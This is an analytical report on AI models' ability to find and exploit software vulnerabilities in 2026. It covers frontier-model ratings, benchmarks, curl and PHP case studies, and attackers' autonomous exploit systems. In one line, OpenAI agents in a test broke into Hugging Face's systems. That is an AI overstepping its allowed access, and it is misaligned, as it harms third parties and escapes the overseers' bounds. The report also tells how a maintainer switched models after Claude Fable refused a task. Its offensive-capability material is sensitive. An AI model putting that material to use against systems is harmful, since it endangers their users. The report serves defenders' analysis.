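OpenAI's risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a formal scale for such abilities. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

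A model can reach Critical under the framework in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The part about zero-days requires both discovery and exploitation, so a model that found every flaw in a browser but could exploit none of them would not meet it. OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025, and a month later Heelan reported the previously unknown Linux kernel flaw that o3 had found. Both could be right, because the scale measures how much a model could help an attack, and a rating below High doesn't mean that a model can't find zero-days.

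On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this view the night before, after only a few days of test results. All its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High or below. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at that level.

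### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI reports four main results, all from the version it offers approved defenders under its Daybreak Blue program. The generally available version refuses more requests.

Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. In May, Mythos Preview had run its own code on fewer than half of the benchmark's flaws. The score is almost no evidence of an ability to discover flaws, because the benchmark supplies the patch. OpenAI was also unsure whether Astra had learned about the flaws and their fixes in training, since both had been public for some time.

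So the company built a new set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra exploited these flaws to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it wrote much less text, which makes each attempt cheaper. The exact rates would be uncertain with only 20 flaws, but the comparison answers the worry that Astra owed its perfect score entirely to old material.

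While working on the flaws it had been given in this test, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in a chain of exploits. Though incidental to the test, this was the most telling result for discovery. OpenAI was reporting the zero-days to the maintainers when it published the result. Models in *ExploitGym* had also turned to flaws other than the one supplied, but the software was old, so those flaws may not have been new.

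OpenAI doesn't say whether its instructions encouraged Astra to look for other flaws. Even if they did, the task was to exploit known ones. An attack on a browser usually needs several flaws, because each layer of defence has to be broken separately, so a single supplied flaw may not have been enough. If that is why Astra looked for more, discovery had become part of writing an exploit, whereas in 2024 GPT-4 needed a person to find the flaw first.

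OpenAI's experts also led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to complete control. These tests kept the layers of defence that Anthropic had left out of its Firefox comparison, so each success is stronger evidence of capability than one of the 181 Firefox successes.

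The evidence for discovery and exploitation on very difficult targets is therefore strong, but it is weaker for two other parts of the threshold. The threshold requires "many" systems, and the published results cover only one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work "without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with tests that experts led, unless their involvement ended once they had set the task. OpenAI may have further results that it can't publish, and it is safer for a company to overrate a model as Critical than to underrate it. But the published results alone don't establish the full claim.

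Press reports add little because they rely on the same material. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, describes the model's abilities in almost the same words as the company's announcement.

Axios also calls this the first time any model has posed a Critical risk, but that is true only of models OpenAI has rated. Anthropic doesn't use OpenAI's scale, and the zero-day exploits it claimed for Mythos Preview in April, in every major operating system and browser, seem as if they could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Astra seems stronger at exploitation, judging by *ExploitBench*. Even so, the date OpenAI first used the label is a poor guide to when such models first existed.

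Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents taking *ExploitGym* had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in an incident that didn't involve Astra.

### The PHP flaws

An older model made the most consequential find of the autumn: two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password, and PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that governments from the United States to Japan told organisations to install the fixes or consider taking their sites offline. Wikipedia took some services down until it had installed them.

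OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits a security company, Calif, with using GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws. OpenAI had rated that model High, below its top rating of Critical, so a model didn't need the top rating to find a flaw that endangered the web. Another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. When two groups of defenders find the same flaw within a short time, attackers may well find it soon after.

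It is less clear that this was a discovery in the strict sense. The flaws had been in PHP for decades, and early reports described them as missed all that time. But in November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem before it became public. That would mean it was not a zero-day, although it had no patch.

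If only the maintainers knew about the flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol can't have read about it, and Calif's find is still evidence that the model could help discover it. However, the main thing missing may have been knowledge of how much damage the flaw could do, rather than knowledge that something was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* supports this reading, describing a bug that had stumped human developers for two years and that researchers with AI turned into working exploits in two weeks. Wiz said that exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". On this account, flaws in PHP, like those in browsers, had been tolerable as long as nobody could exploit them.

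Fixing the flaws took two months because it required major changes to the core of the language. Meanwhile, OpenAI had found several other significant flaws, and said it expected similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months" (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

### An hour's work on Java

One came within four weeks, again from Calif. On 17 November the company published a critical flaw in OpenJDK, the free software that runs Java programs. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reports that researcher Quang Luong found it in about an hour with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for under $200. The flaw is a memory error in a fast version of a text decoder, written by hand for certain processors. Calif used it to break into Keycloak, a popular login system, without an account, and reported that the same was possible in several other products.

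This time discovery and exploitation were both quick. Calif says that AI agents built most of its exploit chains nearly on their own, although each product needed different steps. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security estimated that the first exploit took a few hours to develop. In 2017, when people did this work, Ablon and Bogart estimated that it took about three weeks.

Like the $50 for OpenBSD, the $200 covers only the search that succeeded. It leaves out any searches in which Luong or his colleagues found nothing, and Calif itself compared the find to looking for copper and striking gold. The $200 also leaves out Luong's own work, including his decision that OpenJDK was worth an hour. Calif calls people who work this way centaurs, "part human, part AI". GPT-6 Sol had less human help when it found 116 flaws in Kim and colleagues' Windows search, but most of those flaws were mild, and the Java flaw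 was much more serious.

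## How much of the advance was the model: spending, cheaper models and false alarms

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics soon replied that much cheaper models could find the same flaws, and that companies were finding more because they were spending more on the search. If the sceptics were right, defenders had lost much of the discovery margin before April without noticing.

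### Seven months ahead at exploitation

In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on discovery and exploitation separately. To measure exploitation, it combined benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The jump in exploitation was therefore very probably real, though its size is uncertain.

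Some of the disagreement arose because people were testing two models with the same name. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Testers who had only the early version correctly reported that they saw no leap. Models also already scored too near the maximum on several older benchmarks for those tests to separate the April version from GPT-5.5.

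Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models had not already saturated, so it counted recorded flaws instead. At 21 notable organisations, flaws rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing, the programme that gave these companies the model, also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was paying for searches through a similar programme.

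A made-up example shows why spending matters. Suppose the 21 organisations spent $1 million on searching and recorded 100 severe flaws in an average month of 2025, then recorded 362 in May 2026. If they still spent $1 million that May, they found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar, and a better model is the obvious explanation. But if they spent $3.6 million, they found about as many per dollar as before, and the old model might have done just as well.

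If they spent $8.5 million, they found only 43 flaws per million dollars. Even an unchanged method could have produced that lower rate, because searchers find the easy flaws first. In Lohn and Jackson's model of many people working separately, an unchanged method needs about 8.5 times the effort to find 3.6 times as many flaws. The rise in finds could therefore reflect a much better AI model or no improvement at all, depending on how much they spent, which nobody has published.

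Epoch AI had no comparison group either, because it chose companies that were using Mythos Preview. People and other models may also have found some of the flaws.

One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model searches the same OSS-Fuzz projects. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and its successor, Mythos 5, 80%. (In April Anthropic had reported crashes at only 9% of entry points for Mythos Preview, so the set-up must have been different.) Mythos Preview's rate was thus a quarter higher than that of Opus 4.8, a real gain but a much smaller one than the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181. It may understate the advance in April, though, when the model to improve on was the older Opus 4.6.

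Glasswing's partners were enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that several leading models together had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These companies had received Mythos Preview free, and none of them published a comparison at equal cost.

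Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. On this account, discovery improved partly because the model got better at writing exploits.

### Small models and a single function

The test that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview's best-known find, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, another explained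 it partly, and a third classed the code as robust.

The Decoder reported this in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a headline that went further than Fort did. He wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable but claimed that discovery didn't depend on it.

But Fort had done most of the searching for the models by giving them a single function and sometimes a hint about the kind of mistake to consider. A commenter in the discussion under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted finding a needle in a haystack with "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Anthropic's whole search of OpenBSD had cost about 400 times as much as the run that succeeded, and even that run had more to search than Fort's models did.

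Fort acknowledges both points and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would do alone. He argues that a good harness would narrow the search anyway, as Anthropic's does by ranking files. He is partly right, but Anthropic still needed a thousand runs after the ranking.

A second test showed that the models often reported a flaw in repaired code, which is a more serious weakness. A reader, Chase Brower, had given one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version.

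If a model behaved this way on a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, it would flag all ten and about 6,660 sound ones. Most sound code probably looks less suspicious than a newly repaired function, so the real number should be lower. Even so, a model that flags so many sound functions hardly narrows the search. One of the six models, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes on either version, though three runs on one function are a small sample.

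Fort answers that the rest of the system has to remove the false alarms. AISLE's record is better evidence for this than the small-model test. By April it had more than 180 CVE entries in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in one release of the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE had found these flaws since mid-2025 using models from several companies, and outside maintainers had confirmed them. Fort doesn't say which models found which flaws or how much his staff contributed, so the record is evidence that such systems could find many flaws before Mythos Preview, but not that small models could.

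### Public models that did the searching

The OpenBSD flaw was in code that Niels Provos had added in November 1998. In a post republished in August 2026 by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes giving the old code to IronCurtain, a harness he had built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but couldn't prove it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced a crash with some steering from Provos. Both models came out before Anthropic announced the flaw, so their training data is unlikely to have included it, but Provos already knew that the code contained a flaw.

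His later searches didn't have this problem. They found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old memory error and confirmed it with a sanitizer, without human steering. Provos then used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to work out how serious the error was.

A run cost about $150 with Opus and about $30 with Sonnet or GLM 5.1. Provos doesn't say how many runs found nothing, so the cost per flaw is unknown. He hadn't named the projects because their maintainers were still preparing fixes. He also reports that a smaller model couldn't run the workflow. Recognising a flaw in a function is evidently easier than running a search for one, which is a problem for anyone hoping to scan everything with the cheapest models.

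The security company Forescout tested 50 models in 2025. Of these, 55% failed to find simple flaws in short code samples, and 93% failed to write exploits. In 2026 it tested eight models, and all eight found the flaws in the samples. The comparison overstates the progress, because Forescout picked these eight from the previous year's best performers and other models with strong benchmark scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* mixes up the two rounds and gives the impression that the 2026 results cover 50 models.

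Forescout then gave the eight models real code, an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. The company knew that this version contained serious flaws, and it removed some of the easier ones. Each model made five attempts to find a flaw that would let an attacker run commands. Of the 40 attempts, five succeeded, seven found nothing and 28 ended in what Forescout counted as false alarms. (One of the 28 was a real flaw, but of a less serious kind.)

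Three models succeeded at least once. Only Opus 4.6 found a previously unknown flaw, in one of its five attempts. Forescout's analysts had missed that flaw when they examined the program by hand. Four of the five open-weight models produced only false alarms, including GLM-5, an earlier version of the model that succeeded in IronCurtain. The newer version may simply be better, but Provos's harness also made it check suspected flaws by running code.

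Forescout's next search shows how much of the work can be sorting real flaws from false alarms. An open-source system called RAPTOR, which combines AI agents with ordinary code scanners, raised 72 alerts about a newer version of OpenNDS and discarded 66 of them. Another agent rejected four of the remaining six after testing them against a running copy of the program. The last two were real and previously unknown. An ordinary scanner had flagged both, so the AI's main contribution was to rule out the other 70.

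Rik Ferguson, a Forescout vice president, conceded to Infosecurity Magazine that public models might not match Mythos Preview's scale, speed and quality.

### What happened to curl

The data-transfer tool curl, with perhaps thirty billion installations, has the longest public record of AI searches for bugs in a single program. During 2025 and early 2026, worthless AI-written reports became so common that the maintainers stopped paying for bug reports on 1 February 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer.

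AI tools were already finding real vulnerabilities, even as bad reports came in. In his weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six security reports were clearly AI slop, but that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. By May 2026, AISLE's system and two others had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities.

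Mythos Preview therefore had a hard target. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes how someone with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines for him and sent him a report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team rejected three as documented behaviour and a fourth as an ordinary bug, which left one vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

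Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools, though he noted that this was only one program. He also stressed that AI tools in general were much better than the older code analysers, and that a project that hadn't yet used them would probably find a huge number of flaws by doing so.

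On 11 June Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Two weeks later curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that four were of medium severity and 14 of low severity, and that one was 25 years old. The next two releases, in September and October, brought the total to 49. Some of these flaws may have been in new code, but neither the earlier tools nor a single scan by Mythos Preview had come close to finding all of curl's vulnerabilities.

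Many more people were searching by then. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. AISLE, which found six of the 18 flaws, says that Stenberg's post about Mythos Preview set off the wave. One scan with the most famous model found one flaw, while many people using many tools found most of the others, which is a small example of the spending confound.

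Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) says that various tools rival Mythos at finding and exploiting critical zero-days, and cites AISLE's six flaws as evidence. None of the 18 was critical or even high-severity, so they support only a claim about finding minor flaws.

Later results complicate Stenberg's verdict. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which she found with the company's new OSS Scanner service. It was a use-after-free, a memory error that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The Mythos report in May had listed no memory errors. Stenberg doesn't say whether the flaw was already in the code in May, and Anthropic hasn't told him which model the scanner uses. A better model, a longer search or a bug introduced after May could each explain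 the discovery.

In November the same service sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The table compares it with two earlier searches.

| Search of curl | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 |
| A Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

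The middle row comes from *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, and its 22 issues weren't all claimed to be vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged all five confirmed flaws in the November batch to be minor. Another 36 reports described real bugs with no security importance, three described no bug, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. The curl team had recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the last figure in the table.

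So 41 of the 45 reports were about something real. Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that the volume of accurate ones wears the maintainers out. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and since 26 October they have handled minor flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will help. The AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Every mistaken "vulnerability" takes up some of an expert's time, even when the bug is real.

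### Three models and one shared flaw

The security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same harness and the same code from three popular open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms and documented behaviour, 121 possible issues remained. One of these was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

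Some of this difference may be chance, because two runs of the same model also find different things. But the web-service study by Galea Curmi and Wilde implied that a second run repeats at least half of the first run's finds, whereas in Echo's test only 21 of the 121 issues turned up with more than one model. So the models probably do tend to find different flaws. Repeated runs of each model would have settled the question, but Mitchell doesn't mention any.

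As in the Windows test by Kim and colleagues, the low overlap means that a defender who searches with only one model would miss many of the issues the others find. It also suggests that the three models together missed many vulnerabilities, since they would have found mostly the same ones if they had been close to finding everything. That inference is weaker if many of the 100 aren't real vulnerabilities, and Echo calls them only potential issues.

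The search cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.1 had the most findings that survived checking, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the other two missed, but was the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Somebody with $300 might find more by running the two cheaper models several times, though Echo didn't test that.

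Checking the findings could easily cost more than the search. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed in 2024, having a person spend only ten minutes on each of the 446 findings would cost about $3,700, or about ten times the $355 that the three searches cost in total. Echo used automatic testing for part of this work, which confirmed the severity of 31 of the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical.

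Echo's executives concluded that finding flaws is now cheap and delivering fixes is the hard part. AISLE concluded that the system around the model matters most. Forescout concluded that organisations need to know every device on their networks, and Anthropic that its model was exceptional. Each conclusion suits the company's business. This doesn't justify rejecting the data, and the confirmed flaws are real whoever found them, but all four companies chose what to test and what to publish.

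### A reporter's six hours

Greg Otto, a CyberScoop journalist who says he is better with words than code, tried to find a vulnerability. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes using two freely available models, one of them Google's Gemini Flash 3.8. Gemini suggested WordPress plugins as a promising place to look, especially those that manage files. Otto picked one with more than 40,000 installations and followed the AI's directions without understanding many of the terms.

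He found, tested and reported a real flaw in six hours. It allowed cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page causes a logged-in administrator's browser to make unintended changes to the site. An outside organisation confirmed it within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

The models supplied nearly all the skill needed for this kind of flaw. Otto contributed patience and, with advice, a sensible choice of target. His success doesn't show how often a beginner would succeed, since a newspaper is less likely to publish an account of someone who spent six hours and found nothing. The flaw was also a common type of web vulnerability, in a plugin that had probably received far less scrutiny than curl or OpenBSD.

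His experiment also left work for other people. Otto could spend just an afternoon on the search because somebody else would decide whether the result was real. If thousands of people do the same, each search still takes little effort, but a few reviewers and maintainers have to check all the results, as happened at curl.

### A slow change that looked sudden

The evidence suggests that the defenders' margin in discovery eroded gradually. AISLE was finding flaws in OpenSSL in 2025, AI tools had found all three of curl's pending vulnerabilities that December, and Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Hardly anyone was measuring this change, because CyberGym's headline score covered reproducing known flaws and companies rarely disclosed how much they had searched.

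False alarms also hid the change. Heelan's ratio for o3 was one true report to 50 false ones. If a maintainer needs 15 minutes to judge each report, finding one real flaw takes nearly 13 hours, and most maintainers would reasonably call such a tool useless. At the rate of curl's November batch, it takes about two and a quarter hours to reach a confirmed vulnerability and 16 minutes to reach a real bug of any kind. The comparison is rough because the two cases differ in code and standards. As the share of true reports rises, reading them eventually becomes worth the time, and maintainers who pass that point within a few months will experience a steady improvement as a sudden one. An attacker willing to read 50 reports for one zero-day would have found the tool worth using earlier.

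The model may still matter more than AISLE's slogan about the system suggests. In Kim and colleagues' Windows test, where every model could write the same amount of text, GPT-6 Sol found about six times as many flaws as the best open-weight model. Cheaper models might close some of that gap with more runs for the same money. Nobody has yet published a large comparison at equal cost that counts false alarms, so the share of the 2026 rise due to better models remains unknown. The exploitation benchmarks, by contrast, gave every model the same flaws, so a larger number of places to search can't explain Mythos Preview's lead there.

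## 2026: what attackers and defenders have done with the capability

Attackers used about 11 zero-days a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from eight a month in 2025. They would be using far more if the loss of the discovery margin had already changed much in practice. Attacks on known flaws grew faster than zero-day attacks, and most of the clear evidence of attackers using AI also involves known flaws. Nearly all of these figures come from Google, which can only count attacks that somebody has detected.

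### The first zero-day exploit made with AI

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password bypass the second login check, two-factor authentication, in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a browser. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google alerted the tool's makers and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

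Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. It based this on the exploit's code, which was full of explanatory comments, had detailed help menus and textbook formatting, and included a made-up severity score.

The signs are good evidence that a model wrote the program but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. The type of flaw is at least consistent with Google's view. The developer had wrongly trusted something and built an exception for it into the second check. A fuzzer would miss this kind of logic flaw, while a model reading the code might see that the exception defeats the purpose of the check. A careful human reader might see it too, so discovery by AI is plausible but unproven.

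The same report describes a hacking group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published CVEs and test proofs of concept for them. The group was working on known flaws, at a scale Google says would be impractical without AI.

### What Google's counts show

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws for effects of AI. The data run from January 2025 to August 2026, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google recorded 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The table converts these totals into monthly averages.

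| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws, by subtraction | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The third row is based on the assumption that the totals include the zero-days. If they do, attackers exploited about two and a half times as many known flaws per month as in 2025, while their use of zero-days rose by about 40%. Google concluded that fast attacks with high-risk exploits drove the increase "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

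Zero-days account for about three of the seven extra exploited flaws per month, and possibly half, because the 2025 average of eight is rounded. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives the exact 2025 total as 90, or 7.5 a month, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Eleven a month would be 132 a year, about a third more than in 2023.

Google Cloud's review of 2025 also defines "zero-day" more broadly than the strict meaning, as any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, even if the maintainer already knew about it. The review doesn't establish how attackers found the zero-days, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI.

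Google's later count of 22 exploited zero-days in August alone is more worrying (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). If attackers had started using models to find large numbers of flaws, a high count like this would be the first sign. But the count covers only one month, and attackers often use several zero-days together. At least two of the August zero-days came from attacks on a single product.

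The number of disclosed flaws grew much more than the number of attacks. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and a handful of suppliers, including a maker of router firmware, accounted for many of them. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, which is roughly the same share as in 2025, going by the annual totals.

The flaws AI finds are more dangerous than average. Half of those that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google mostly attributes this to people using their agents to search sensitive software. The sample is also incomplete, since CVE entries have no standard label for AI finds and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number.

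### Attacks that start from a disclosure

One of those AI discoveries shows how a defender's find can help attackers. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more were within seven days. Google doesn't report that these groups used AI, and after the disclosure they didn't need to discover the flaw themselves.

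In August attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a second wave, probably also using exploits built by models, and hit hundreds of organisations. The evidence that attackers used AI concerns only this second wave, and Riley does not say how the first attackers found the flaws.

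By November Google had found a system that attacked known flaws without human direction. Its analysts discovered the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server its operators had left exposed. It uses several models to monitor popular web software for new patches, identify the flaw each patch repairs, and write and run an exploit. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data from victims pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites. Two months earlier Google had said it hadn't yet seen a fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

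The stolen data on the server is good evidence that some attacks succeeded, but it is harder to establish from the server's contents that no person helped with any of them. Still, the system could carry out an entire attack by itself, and Google expects others to use similar systems.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first example the group had identified of attackers automating "vulnerability discovery" as well as exploitation. The system starts from patches, so this isn't discovery in the strict sense. Google suggests that attackers may prefer known flaws because a patch gives the model limited material to study, while a search for a zero-day may take a long time and find nothing.

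Automation has not made every attacker competent. After PHP's maintainers released their fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work. Otto notes that AI had probably written them. Systems that attack without supervision leave many traces, so they are easier to detect for now. Other groups have used open-source agent frameworks for individual steps, including during a break-in at an American aerospace organisation.

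### When a rumour is enough

After a vulnerability is reported but before its patch is published, some people know about the flaw and others can guess. Maintainers have long relied on this period being safe, but in August Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, found that it no longer was.

He was handling a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the report arrived on 11 August and the proposed fix was made public three days later. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that this stage normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. This time, Willison recounts, his own website was receiving probes for this kind of flaw within about ten minutes of the fix going public. The release with the fix came out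 on 22 August, so for about a week anyone could read the proposed fix while users had no release to install.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) was more troubled that his own agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of it, so anyone who had heard that much could have attacked before the fix was public. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

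A rumour like this gives a model less information than a patch does, but it still makes discovery much easier because it reveals that a flaw exists, which library it is in, and roughly what kind it is. CyberGym's descriptions provide about as much information, and the best models can reproduce most flaws from them. Madhavapeddy's result is therefore less surprising than the title of his post suggests, but it matters just as much to a maintainer.

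It is also a single case, and he could recognise the flaw when an agent found it because he already knew the answer. A stranger would have to test each suggestion, and a model that expects a flaw may report one that isn't there, as several small models did with the repaired FreeBSD function. The probes on his website didn't depend on what he knew, because strangers sent them without his help. They show that somebody was watching for fixes and acting on them almost at once, although he couldn't tell whether a language model was involved.

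During coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maintainer keep the flaw secret under an embargo, which works only while outsiders can't learn of the flaw in some other way. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that attackers no longer need to wait for a disclosure because "they can ask their own LLM". Maintainers used to owe a finder a quick answer in return for a rare insight and a promise of silence. If anyone can get the same insight from a model, he argues, the scarce thing is the work of judging which reports are real.

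The PHP flaws suggest he goes a little too far. The security company Wiz found the first of them on 19 August with help from two models, according to the timeline Willison reproduces. The fixes came out nine weeks later. The embargo held for nearly all of that time, even though two companies had found the flaws independently, but word leaked the day before the release. According to an account Willison quotes, no technical details got out at first, but the maintainers moved the release forward by a day, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Copies of the video spread after Calif deleted it, and outsiders built their own exploits sooner as a result.

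A vulnerability can still stay secret for weeks if few people know about it and the fix stays private. But publishing a fix without explaining its purpose now gives almost none of the protection it once did. Maintainers can respond by preparing patches entirely in private and releasing the fixed version as soon as the patches become public, though this is awkward for open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review changes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's conclusion that projects need faster patching and release processes.

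### Early access and the backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue are attempts to give defenders a head start, which helps only to the extent that defenders fix the flaws they find. Glasswing's partners include Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

Patching has been slow. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. If all 75 patches came after Glasswing was announced six and a half weeks earlier, maintainers were patching nearly 12 flaws a week, and at that rate the other 455 or so would take about nine more months. That estimate may be too long, because some of the reports had probably only just arrived, or too short, because it leaves out new reports and the time users take to install each patch.

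The money also went mainly to finding vulnerabilities. According to Willison, Glasswing offered $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can spend the credits on writing patches too, but a model can't take over a maintainer's responsibility for deciding whether to accept a change that millions of people will run.

Volunteers have felt this most. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, and more than 40 in one month of the summer of 2026. About three-quarters of those contain something that needs attention, so he can't dismiss them as slop. He uses AI tools to sort the reports and draft fixes, but the work has still taken up a huge amount of his time. GitHub now takes three to four weeks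 to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so he has to release fixes before they have numbers.

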